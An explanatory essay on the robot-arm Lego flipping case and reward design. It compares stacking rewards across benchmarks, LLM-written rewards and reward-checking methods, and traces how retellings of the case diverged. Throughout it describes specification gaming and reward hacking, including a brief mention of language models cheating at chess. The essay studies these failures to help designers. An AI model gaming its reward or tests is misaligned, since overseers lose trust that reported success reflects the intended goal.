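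DeepMind returned to Duplo bricks in dm_control (2020). Since no single marker can follow an object's lowest point, its lifting task puts one on every corner and uses the height of the lowest one. For stacking, the code compares the positions of the lower brick's studs with those of the matching holes in the upper brick. If the upper brick is upside down, its holes are on top, roughly 2 cm or more from the studs, so it doesn't count as stacked. The formula therefore checks orientation without using an angle. A brick rotated 180 degrees about its vertical axis still counts as stacked, since it fits equally well.

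### When the shape of the object matters

DeepMind's *Beyond Pick-and-Place* (Lee, Devin et al., 2021) introduced RGB-Stacking, a benchmark with 152 objects made by stretching, slanting or otherwise deforming a cube. The orientation of these objects matters a great deal. A Sawyer arm has 20 seconds to put a red object on a blue one, with a green one in the way. Some blue objects have a slanted face pointing up, and the arm may have to use the red object as a tool to flip the blue one before it can stack them.

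The team first trained policies in simulation, where the reward has five stages. Each stage produces a number $R$ between 0 and 1, and the most advanced stage with $R$ above 0.1 sets the reward for the step:

$$r = \frac{k + R}{5}$$

where $k$ is the number of earlier stages.

| Stage | What the arm has to do | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reach and grasp | Bring the gripper to the red object and close it | Up to 0.2 |
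| Lift | Raise the centre of the red object from 5.5 to 10 cm with the gripper closed | 0.22 to 0.4 |
| Hover | Bring that centre towards a point 4 cm above the centre of the blue object | 0.42 to 0.6 |
| Stack | Place it within 3 cm of that point sideways and 1 cm vertically | 0.8 |
| Leave | Keep the stack in place and move the gripper away above it | 0.82 to 1 |

The lift stage corresponds to the 2017 grasp bonus, but Lee and colleagues multiply height by a grasp term:

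$$R_{\text{lift}} = g \cdot \frac{z - 5.5}{10 - 5.5}$$

Here $z$ is the height of the object's centre in centimetres, and the fraction stays between 0 and 1. The grasp term $g$ is 1 when the gripper's sensor detects a grasp. Otherwise it depends on how far the fingers have closed, and it reaches 0.5 when they are fully closed with nothing between them.

The height condition is safe for compact objects. A 5 cm cube lying flat has its centre at 2.5 cm, and even a cube balanced on one corner reaches just 4.3 cm. But one of the red objects is 15 cm long. If it stands on end, its centre is 7.5 cm up and the height fraction is 0.44 without any lifting. An arm that closes its empty fingers would then have $R_{\text{lift}} = 0.22$ and earn 0.24 per step, slightly more than it could earn for properly gripping the object on the floor.

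The hover stage is easier to exploit because its printed formula depends only on the distance between the centre of the red object and the point above the blue one. The formula doesn't require a grasp or a minimum height, and its value exceeds the 0.1 cutoff at any distance below about 17 cm. If both objects lie on the basket floor with their centres 2 cm up and 5 cm apart, the red centre is 6.4 cm from the hover point. This gives $R_{\text{hover}} = 0.64$ and a reward of 0.53 per step, so pushing the objects together would earn more than anything in the lift stage.

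The simulation that DeepMind released for the task closes most of this gap by rewarding hovering only when the centre of the red object is at least 5 cm above the basket floor. The 15 cm object would still meet this condition if it stood on end.

These are calculations from the formulas, and Lee and colleagues don't report any policy that behaved this way. Their gripper always points straight down and can turn only about a vertical axis, so the arm can't stand a long object on end just by rotating its wrist. Popov's team left all the joints free, which made turning objects over much easier. The finished stack also earns more per step than any of these poses. The trained policies stacked successfully in 79.3 per cent of episodes in simulation, averaged over five sets of objects.

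The stack stage has another misprint. Its vertical condition withholds the reward if $z_{\text{top}} - z_{\text{bottom}} + 0.04$ is greater than 0.01, in metres. Taken literally, this requires the red object to be at least 3 cm lower than the blue one. The accompanying text gives the sensible version, in which the red object must be within 1 cm of a point 4 cm above the blue one.

### A separate test for success

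Lee and colleagues didn't use the five-stage reward to decide how well the arm could stack. They call stacking "surprisingly difficult to define" for many shapes, and they wrote separate tests for evaluation. In simulation, a stack counts if it meets all of these conditions:

- The centres of the two objects are no more than 5 cm apart horizontally.
- The centre of the red object is at least 2 cm higher than that of the blue one.
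- The red object touches the blue one.
- The red object touches neither the robot nor the basket.

The last condition requires the arm to let go. It also rules out the long object standing on end and the two objects lying side by side, because in both cases the red object touches the basket. A policy that collected the hover reward in either of these ways would have had a fairly high return but a success rate near zero.

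On the real robot, cameras tracked only the centre of each object, and the team had no simulator to detect contact. They required the red object's centre to be within 3 cm of the blue object's centre horizontally and more than 2.5 cm above it, with the gripper fully open. They set no upper limit on height because the centre of a long object may be far above the blue one. In principle, an object falling past at the right moment could pass this test, so the team counted an episode as a success only if the objects were stacked at the end.

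Neither test checks the red object's orientation. The benchmark accepts any stable arrangement, so it doesn't require this check, but the same tests would not be enough for Duplo bricks.

### Three current benchmarks

ManiSkill is a widely used collection of simulated robot tasks. In its *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_cube*, a robot has to put a red cube on a green one, both with 4 cm sides, and let go. The reward doesn't test whether the cube has been lifted. While the gripper is away from the red cube, the reward is between 0 and 2 per step, depending on the distance between them. Once the simulator detects a grasp, the reward is between 4 and 5, depending on how close the cube is to its destination.

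Flipping or tipping the cube earns no extra reward because of the grasp check, so an arm that pushes the cube over on the table stays in the lowest reward band. The check also removes the gap in reward that Popov's arm met when it lowered the brick, because an arm holding the cube keeps its grasp reward all the way down. The reward rises to at least 6 when the red cube reaches the right place, and a complete success earns 8.

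The position test requires the centres of the cubes to be 4 cm apart vertically, to within 5 mm, and no more than about 3.3 cm apart horizontally. A cube balanced on one edge would fail because its centre would be 8 mm too high. Success also requires the red cube to be still and the gripper to have released it. This rules out cubes that are within the horizontal limit but more than 2 cm off centre, which fall when released because their weight is beyond the edge of the cube below.

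This test would be too weak for Duplo bricks. Even if we adjust the expected height to their size, an upside-down brick with its studs between those of brick 2 could be within both limits. The ManiSkill task doesn't need to guard against this, because its cubes are the same on every side.

robosuite, a set of robot simulations built on MuJoCo, includes a task with an explicit limit on tilt. Two arms have to lift a pot by its handles. The shaped reward pays up to 1.5 for the height of the pot, but only if the pot has tilted by no more than 30 degrees. The reward for complete success has the same limit. An arm that turned the pot upside down would therefore get nothing for its height, whichever point on the pot the program measured.

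In another robosuite task, one arm passes a hammer to the other, and the reward depends on whether the handle is above a certain height. This resembles the Lego case because the handle is one part of an object that can tilt. An arm could in principle raise the handle above a low threshold while the head stayed on the table. For full success, the second arm must also be the only one gripping the handle, so a hammer leaning on something doesn't count. The documentation doesn't include the threshold, the exact point measured on the handle, or any report of an arm exploiting the rule.

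A third approach is to describe what rests on what. In *Stack Two Cubes*, a task from the RoboEval benchmark, the lower cube must rest on the table, the upper cube must rest on the lower one, and the two must not touch the table at the same time. This definition contains no heights, so a designer can't measure them from the wrong point, but it depends on the simulator detecting contacts reliably. RoboVerse's *StackPyramid*, in which a blue cube has to lie across two others, combines the two approaches. The blue cube must be still and within half a cube's size of its target position, and the robot must not be grasping any of the three cubes.

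The table compares the main tasks with each other. "Not used" means that the formula or published description contains no such test.

| Task | Point measured | Lift test | Stack test | Orientation | Contact or release | An object tipped or flipped on the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning by Playing*, simulated blocks | None for stacking | Not used | Red cube touches the other block | Not used | Must not touch the robot or ground | Earns no stacking reward |
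| dm_control, Duplo bricks | Studs and holes; lowest corner for lifting | Lowest corner has risen | Studs close to matching holes | Follows from the holes | Not used | Lowest corner stays down |
| RGB-Stacking, training reward | Centre | 5.5 to 10 cm, times a grasp term | Centre near a point 4 cm above the other centre | Not used | Gripper must move away for the full reward | A long object on end can count as partly lifted |
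| RGB-Stacking, simulated evaluation | Centre | Not used | Centre at least 2 cm higher and roughly aligned | Not used | Objects must touch; robot and basket must not | Fails, because it touches the basket |
| ManiSkill, cubes | Centre | Grasp check, no height | Within 5 mm of the right height | Not used | Cube must be still and released | Earns no grasp reward |
| robosuite, pot | Unspecified point on the pot | Height above the table | No stack | Tilt of at most 30° | Separate reward for grasping each handle | Earns no lifting reward beyond 30° |
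| *Stack Two Cubes* | None | Not used | One cube rests on the other | Not used | Defined by what rests on what | Fails |

Only the robosuite pot task limits an object's angle. Leaving out this limit does no harm with cubes, but it is risky when someone reuses a cube reward for an object with a top and a bottom, because the formula will run without an error and will probably work as long as the object stays upright.

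### Rewards written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly had language models write reward code of this kind. The best-known early system is Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues described in *Eureka: Human-Level Reward Design via Coding Large Language Models* (2023). It gives OpenAI's GPT-4 the source code of the simulated environment and a one-sentence description of the task. GPT-4 then writes a reward function using the measurements named in the code, such as the positions of the objects and fingers.

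The first attempt is often poor, so Eureka works in rounds:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 different reward functions.
2. The system trains a policy with each one that runs without an error.
3. It scores every policy with a separate measure of success, which a person has written for the task.
4. It takes the best reward function and returns it to GPT-4 with a summary of the training run. The summary lists how each part of the reward and the success measure changed over time.
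5. GPT-4 writes 16 new versions, and the process starts again.

Ma and colleagues ran five rounds on each of 29 simulated tasks. On 83 per cent of the tasks, Eureka's rewards led to better policies than rewards written by human experts, with an average improvement of 52 per cent.

The summary is more informative than a single return, but in the Lego task it would not have distinguished flipping the brick from lifting it. If GPT-4 had written a grasp bonus with the wrong reference point, the grasp term would have risen early and stayed high while the stacking term remained at zero. An arm that lifts the brick and holds it in the air produces the same pattern. GPT-4 might reasonably have concluded that grasping was solved and that it should increase the reward for moving towards brick 2. Under the new reward, the arm could have flipped the brick and then pushed it across the table.

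Eureka's separate success measure offers better protection. If even one of the 16 candidate rewards led to some real stacks, it would score higher than a candidate that led to flips, and the system would keep it. Eureka can therefore discard a faulty reward without anyone finding out what was wrong with it. This works only if the success measure is right, and people still had to supply that measure.

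Training a policy for every candidate reward takes a lot of computation. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) designed CARD to avoid much of this training. In CARD, a language model also writes and revises reward code. Before training again, CARD applies the new reward to recorded episodes and checks whether the successful ones receive higher returns than the failures. If they don't, the language model revises the code first. On 10 of 12 tasks from the Meta-World and ManiSkill2 benchmarks, CARD's policies did about as well as, or better than, policies trained with expert-written rewards.

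Such a check might catch the Lego mistake or miss it, depending on which failures were recorded and how close the successes were to them. Under the simplest composite reward, an early flip earns less than a stack finished at step 60, so comparing the two would not reveal the mistake. But a flip at step 20 earns 32.5, while a stack finished at step 140 by an arm that first lifted the brick at step 100 earns 20, so comparing those would reveal it.

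By 2025, researchers were using GPT-4 to write the success criteria as well as the reward for simulated one-arm and two-arm tasks with ABB's YuMi robot. This removes the last piece of code that a person had to supply, but it also makes the reward and the success test less independent. If a language model misunderstands which point a position variable refers to, it can make the same mistake in both, and the success test then won't reveal the error. A person can also repeat a mistake by copying a line from one function to the other.

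### How designers can catch a flip

A rising return shows that the algorithm is collecting more reward, but not how it does so. Plotting each part of the reward separately helps only a little, because the faulty part is the one meant to detect a grasp.

Someone watching a video can tell a flipped brick from a held one in seconds. Video is less useful for finding rare errors, because watching thousands of episodes is impractical and the video shows only what the current policy does. An automatic success test can cover every episode, and it should use different measurements from the reward wherever possible. If a grasp bonus is based on height, for example, the test could check that the fingers are touching the brick and that nothing else is. A flipped brick on the table fails both checks, because it is touching the table and not the fingers.

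Designers can also test a reward before training. For the Lego task, they could place brick 1 upright, upside down, on its side and on its end, with the arm well away from it, and calculate the reward in each pose. The grasp test should be false in all four. This short check would have revealed the wrong reference point if someone had thought to include the upside-down pose.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners. Of those who answered, 92 per cent said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89 per cent said their final rewards were suboptimal.

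Booth and colleagues also watched people with experience in the field design rewards for a small grid world. The agent has to spend as little time hungry as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and food and water are in different places. The participants chose a reward for each combination of hunger and thirst, trained an agent, looked at the result and tried again.

The participants typically judged each situation on its own, by how good it was compared with the others, but the algorithm maximises the total reward over time. An agent that stays beside the water and never eats can accumulate a large return from a modest reward for not being thirsty. The grasp bonus is easy to misjudge in the same way, because it looks small until one adds it up over an episode.

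The other main finding was that people fit their rewards to the algorithm they are using. A reward that worked well with one learning algorithm, or with one set of settings, could fail with another. A successful training run on the Lego task is therefore limited evidence that the reward is sound. A different algorithm might have learned to flip the block under a reward that had seemed fine, or failed to learn this under the faulty one.

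Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) propose a check that doesn't require training a policy. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, they ask a person to rank examples of behaviour from best to worst and then compare this ranking with the one that the reward function produces. Their measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, is based on a standard statistic for comparing rankings, Kendall's tau-b:

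$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(N - T_1)(N - T_2)}}$$

$N$ is the number of pairs of examples. $C$ counts the pairs that are in the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's ranking, and $D$ counts the pairs that are in opposite orders. $T_1$ and $T_2$ count the ties in each ranking. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

We can try this on four Lego episodes, using the simplest composite reward and a person who regards the flip as the worst of them:

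| Episode | Person's rank | Return with the wrong reference point | Return with the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts the brick at step 20 and stacks it by step 60 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Lifts it at step 20 and holds it | 2 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| Lifts it at step 20 and drops it at step 60 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Flips it at step 20 | 4 | 32.5 | 0 |

With the right reference point, all six pairs agree and the coefficient is 1. With the wrong one, four pairs agree, one is reversed because the flip earns more than the dropped brick, and one is tied, so the coefficient falls to $3/\sqrt{30}$, or about 0.55. A designer who saw this would have good reason to look at the individual returns and would quickly notice the flip.

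If we leave out the fourth episode, however, the coefficient is 1 for both rewards. The measure can expose a mistake in a reward only if the ranked episodes include behaviour that reveals it. Demonstrations by a competent person would be a poor choice, since that person would probably never turn the brick over. Episodes from early in training are better, because a clumsy arm knocks objects into positions that a designer might not think of.

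Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who had to choose between reward functions. When participants could see the coefficient, they picked a reward that trained a good policy 41 per cent more often than when they saw only the reward functions. They also reported a cognitive workload about 1.5 times lower, and 82 per cent preferred having the coefficient. The sample was small, and participants chose among finished reward functions, which is easier than writing one.

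## How the case has been retold

Popov and colleagues described the flip in only half a sentence, so people who retold the story had to fill in what had earned the arm its reward, and their versions differ.

Irpan described the block-flipping case in February 2018, in an essay on why deep reinforcement learning so often fails. Krakovna's list of specification gaming examples, which she started that April, also includes it. A third party stored a copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, in April 2024. Krakovna and colleagues opened their April 2020 DeepMind article with the case, and the YouTube channel Rational Animations later retold the article's version in an animated video. In spring 2026, Hasegawa-Johnson summarized the case in three bullet points in *Reward Hacking*, a lecture for a University of Illinois course.

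| Account | What earned the reward | Fixed, or growing with height? | What the arm did | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popov and colleagues, 2017 | Grasping, calculated with the wrong reference point | Fixed in the final reward; not stated for the faulty one | Flipped the brick | Take great care with reward functions |
| Irpan, 2018 | Height of the bottom face, during the initial lift | Sounds as if it grew | Tipped the block over instead of picking it up | The algorithm exploits whatever earns reward, and shaping is hard work |
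| *Specification Gaming Examples*, copy of 2024 | Bottom face above a threshold | Threshold | Flipped the block instead of lifting it | One of dozens of similar cases |
| Krakovna and colleagues, April 2020 | Height of the bottom face "when it is not touching the block" | Sounds as if it grew | Flipped the block instead of stacking it | Reward design matters as well as algorithm design |
| Krakovna's reply to a reader, 2020 | Grasping, inferred from a bottom face above 3 cm | Fixed | Flipped the brick | A clarification only |
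| Rational Animations, after 2020 | Height of the bottom face while the arm isn't touching the block | Suggests a target of one block's height | Flipped the block instead of stacking it | Measurable goals are "leaky", and the stakes rise with capability |
| Hasegawa-Johnson, 2026 | Height of the bottom plane | Sounds as if it grew | Flipped the brick upside down | AI may earn reward in ways its designers didn't imagine |

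The accounts agree that the arm turned the brick over, but they differ on whether the reward was for lifting the brick or for stacking it, and on whether extra height earned extra reward.

### Irpan's version

Like the paper, Irpan places the mistake in the reward for the first part of the task. He is also the first of these writers to identify the wrong reference point as the bottom face. He doesn't explain how he knew, but he may have worked it out from the team's video, which shows the flip, or heard it from someone involved.

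Krakovna's list credits Irpan for the Lego entry, so her later statement about the bottom face may not be independent evidence. But she can't have taken everything from his essay, because it doesn't mention the 3 cm threshold or a fixed bonus.

His wording is looser on other points. He writes that the reward depended on "how high the red block is", which could describe a threshold, but most readers will think a higher block earned more. He also uses "tip" for what the arm does to the block, although he soon calls this flipping. The verb could matter to anyone trying to work out the threshold, because the bottom face is lower when the brick lies on its long side than when it is upside down.

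Irpan draws the mundane lesson that an algorithm rewarded for flipping a block will keep flipping blocks. The designer can switch to a sparse reward, which often gives the algorithm too little to learn from, or keep adding and adjusting reward terms until the algorithm behaves as intended. Irpan calls the second option a very unfulfilling fight and says he has never felt that he learnt anything from it. He reprints one of the stacking formulas and guesses from its many terms that the team spent "a lot" of time on it.

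Irpan also avoids connecting the flip to speculation about future AI. He is sick of stories about paperclip optimisers, imaginary superhuman systems that pursue a trivial goal regardless of the consequences, because present-day failures happen all the time. He doesn't find most of these failures especially clever, since he regards reward hacking as the exception.

In June 2018 Irpan added a note asking anyone using one of his examples to cite the paper it came from. This is normal courtesy, but in the Lego case it sends people to a source that lacks most of the story. Krakovna lists Popov's paper as the original source and Irpan as the person who supplied the example. The 2020 article cites only the paper. A reader who follows that citation will find a mention of the wrong reference point, but nothing about the bottom face or the condition about touching.

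### The entry in Krakovna's list

The entry in *Specification Gaming Examples* is the short retelling closest to Krakovna's clarification. In it, the agent earns its reward when the bottom face of the red block is above "a certain threshold", and it learns to flip the block "instead of lifting it", which is the right comparison. The entry doesn't explain that the reward was a bonus for one stage of the task.

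The copy dates from after the 2020 article, since its header links to it, so we can't tell from the copy how the entry read in 2018 or whether it included the threshold from the start. A reader who followed the link for more detail would have found a less accurate description.

The list also contains an older case with nearly the same mistake. In 2008 Peter Krčah bred simulated creatures for jumping and scored them by the height of the block that started closest to the ground. Instead of jumping, the creatures grew a long vertical pole and flipped over. As with the Lego brick, the designer had chosen a part that started at the bottom, and its height no longer measured the intended behavior once the part was somewhere else.

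Other entries in the list also contain small errors. In one, Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated cyclist circles the goal, but the two researchers reported that it circled its starting point. That error hardly affects the lesson, but the changes to the Lego case are more substantial.

### The condition about touching

In the 2020 article, Krakovna and colleagues write that the agent earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face "when it is not touching the block". This condition isn't in Popov's paper, Irpan's essay or the list entry, and we don't know where it came from.

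The most natural reading of the condition, that the *arm* must not be touching the red block, can't be right for a grasp bonus, because an arm has to touch a brick to grasp it. In her reply, Krakovna describes a bonus for grasping but doesn't mention the condition.

The sentence could also be read with "it" as the red block and "the block" as the blue one. This would fit the published composite rewards quite well, since they give the grasp bonus only while the bricks are not yet stacked. Someone may have tried to put "grasp but not stack" into plain English and written a sentence that most people read differently, but this is a guess that nothing published confirms.

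Rational Animations adopted the first reading and added a rationale. According to the video's script, the researchers reasoned that if the bottom face was as high as one block, and the arm wasn't touching the block, then the red block must be on top of the blue one. This makes sense of the condition, because a block that stays up without the arm must be resting on something. It also explains why a flip would satisfy the formula without stacking the blocks, since a flip raises the bottom face by at least one brick's height.

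But the paper contains no such reasoning. The team's stack test didn't use the bottom face or require the arm to let go, and they used height by itself only to infer a grasp. The video's explanation is a plausible reconstruction of the article's sentence, but it is further from the experiment than the article was.

### Why the differences matter

The table compares what each version's reward would have encouraged, using the dimensions of real Duplo bricks. The fixed bonus is 1. Its threshold is 2 cm because a real brick flipped on the table wouldn't reach 3 cm. In the last two columns, the reward per step is the height in centimetres.

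| Position of brick 1 | Height of its bottom face | Fixed bonus | Reward grows with height | Reward grows with height, but only if the arm isn't touching the brick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upside down on the table, released | 2.3 cm | 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Held upright in the air | 20 cm | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Upright on brick 2, released | 1.9 cm | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Upside down on brick 2, released | 4.2 to 4.6 cm | 1 | 4.2 to 4.6 | 4.2 to 4.6 |

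In her reply, Krakovna describes the version with the fixed bonus, in which the flip earns as much per step as holding the brick in the air.

If the reward grows with height, holding the brick 20 cm up earns almost nine times as much as flipping it, and even a 3 cm lift earns more than the flip. Training could still have got stuck on the flip, but the reward would have favoured lifting, and the case would mainly illustrate poor exploration. Hasegawa-Johnson's slide has this problem because it gives the reward as the height of the bottom plane. A student who took it literally might reasonably ask why the robot didn't lift the brick as high as it could.

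The condition about touching removes that objection, because a held brick no longer earns anything. Oddly, it also makes the flip earn more than a correct stack. An arm that flipped the brick at step 20 would earn 299 over the episode, while one that finished a correct stack at step 60 would earn 171. Only an upside-down stack would earn more than the flip, which puzzled the reader whose question led to Krakovna's clarification.

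The article describes a fairly coherent case of a *wrong final goal*, where the behaviour the designer wants isn't the one that earns the most reward. The paper instead describes a mistake in an *intermediate bonus*. If the faulty version also rewarded stacking, a better search for rewarding behaviour could have led the arm to stack the blocks, whereas with a wrong final goal, a better search only makes the unwanted behaviour more reliable.

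The 2020 article first warns that badly designed shaping rewards can change the best policy, with a boat-racing game as the example. It then warns that the desired outcome is hard to specify even without shaping, with the Lego brick as the example. Krakovna herself described the grasp bonus as a shaping reward, so the flip belongs under the first warning.

The boat race is in some ways the clearer example. OpenAI researchers trained an agent on the game *CoastRunners* and used the game's own score as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there instead of finishing the race. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of surprising AI behaviour, quotes the original report that this earned a score about 20 per cent higher on average than human players. Circling was worth more than racing. Flipping the block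 was worth more than stacking it only if the stack earned nothing extra, or if the 2020 article's description is literally correct.

### The correction that didn't appear

Krakovna had planned a correction, but the page on DeepMind's website still had the old wording on 31 July 2026. The copy on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI safety, still had it on 26 August 2026.

Krakovna and colleagues posted that copy on 6 May 2020, about two weeks after the original. Her clarification is in the comments under the copy, so people reading the article on DeepMind's site won't see it. Hasegawa-Johnson's slide cites the DeepMind page. It leaves out the condition about touching but keeps the impression that more height meant more reward, as one would expect from someone who had read the article but not the comments.

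Understandably, nobody treated the correction as urgent. The article's general argument doesn't depend on the form of the reward, and the animation of the arm turning the brick over is convincing whatever the formula was. The error matters more to people who want to learn to write rewards, because they need to know which part of the formula failed.

### Two perspectives and a spectrum

To explain specification gaming to researchers who might not think of it as a problem, Krakovna and colleagues look at it from two sides. Someone developing learning algorithms wants an agent that achieves whatever objective it is given. Researchers who use Atari games as a benchmark, for instance, are testing whether an algorithm can solve difficult tasks, and it doesn't matter whether it uses a loophole. From this side, specification gaming is "a good sign", since the agent has found a new way to reach the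 objective.

Someone who wants a stack of Lego bricks will see the same behaviour as a failure. According to the article, a useful agent needs both a capable algorithm and a reward that captures the intended outcome.

The distinction is useful, but the flip illustrates it less well than the article suggests. If the arm was training on the composite reward, flipping the block earned far less than stacking it would have, and an algorithm developer would have had no reason to see the flip as a good sign. The flip counts as a success for the algorithm only if the grasp bonus was the whole reward or the objective was the one the article describes.

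The article also places unexpected solutions on a spectrum, from the flipped brick, the product of a bad specification, to Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Dharna and colleagues reproduce an account by David Silver, one of the program's developers, who explains that players learn to make this kind of move only on the third or fourth line of the board. AlphaGo made it on the fifth, and some people thought the operator had misplaced the stone. The move turned out to be brilliant, and Go players have since adopted the idea.

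The article offers no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart, but it isn't hard in these two examples. AlphaGo's objective was to win at Go, which was also what its developers wanted, so any legal move that helped was welcome. In the Lego task, nobody wanted the robot to turn the brick upside down. Telling the two apart is harder when designers haven't decided in advance what they would accept. In DeepMind's later RGB-Stacking benchmark, for example, flipping an object can be part of a good solution.

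Later accounts have continued to pair the case with AlphaGo. Dharna and colleagues, who include Krakovna, argue that the same optimisation process produces both breakthroughs and exploits, and they too begin their cases with Move 37. Hasegawa-Johnson also introduces reward hacking after a section on AlphaGo, but uses Move 167 from the same game. Most observers thought that move was a mistake, but later analysis suggested that it had made a win by a very small margin much more likely.

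### "Already obvious"

The article's first readers on LessWrong liked the writing and the pictures, but some learnt little from it. One commented that most of the content would already be obvious to people on the forum, and that he wasn't sure who it was for. He thought it would be excellent for an undergraduate class that had never heard of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Another agreed that the material was mostly familiar but found the spectrum an interesting way to frame it.

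Krakovna replied that the article was an accessible introduction for machine learning researchers, especially those in reinforcement learning. It connected their view of the problem with a safety perspective and wasn't intended to offer new concepts.

Irpan had had the same argument with himself two years earlier. When OpenAI published the boat race, he was annoyed because it seemed "blindingly obvious" to him that an algorithm does odd things when the reward is wrong. While writing his own essay, he found that the boat video was the most compelling illustration available, and he grudgingly admitted that the post had been good.

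Krakovna has also argued that such examples are useful because there are many of them. She has found that people who hear about a single case tend to answer that the designer could just close that loophole. This is an easy answer to give about the Lego case, since measuring the brick at its lowest point would have prevented the flip on the table. Fifty cases make it easier to see that fixing loopholes one at a time doesn't scale. If the examples are meant to show this, a slightly wrong description of one case does little damage.

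The sceptical reader also questioned the article's division of the problem into three challenges: capturing the human idea of a task in a reward function, avoiding mistaken assumptions about the world, and preventing an agent from tampering with its reward. He asked why we would need the other two if we could do the first perfectly. Krakovna answered that the first is about designing the specification, while the others are about implementing it. Even a perfect concept of the task has to be turned into working code, and that code relies on assumptions.

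Her answer suggests that the flip fits better somewhere other than where the article puts it. The team's idea of inferring a grasp from height was reasonable, but the implementation was flawed. The error looks more like a mistaken assumption than a failure to understand what stacking is.

Another reader doubted that the article would change what researchers do. One of its diagrams describes specification gaming as "valid" from the viewpoint of algorithm design, so algorithm designers could conclude that the problem isn't theirs. Participants in an online safety meeting discussed this and settled on one piece of advice for designers, to talk to safety researchers before deploying such a system in the real world. Krakovna accepted that the call to action could have been clearer. She added that researchers in a position to deploy an advanced system should look for general solutions instead of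 patching each failure.

### The case in recent teaching and research

By 2026 the list had become a standard reference. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites it as evidence that specification gaming has occurred in dozens of real cases, and treats reward hacking as an everyday practical problem as well as a safety concern. The textbook's own examples are generic, such as a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing the task. It recommends logging measures of real success separately from the training reward.

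Hasegawa-Johnson similarly advises in the Illinois lecture that a good metric should be a direct cause of the goal, and that designers should check outcomes often in case the stated goal no longer describes what they want. The height of the bottom face is a poor metric by the first standard, because turning the brick over raises that face without bringing the arm any closer to a stack. The lecture moves from Lego and pinball to language models that cheat at chess, so the flip is a harmless first example before more worrying ones. Rational Animations uses it in a similar way, moving from a simulated brick to medicine and the stock market.

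Dharna and colleagues note that researchers mostly pass such stories on informally, as cautionary tales or amusing anecdotes, and they set out to verify the ones they collected. The scientists involved supplied new first-hand accounts of 16 of the 26 cases. The rest come from the researchers' own papers, posts and interviews, and for some of these Dharna and colleagues wrote to the researchers to clear up details.
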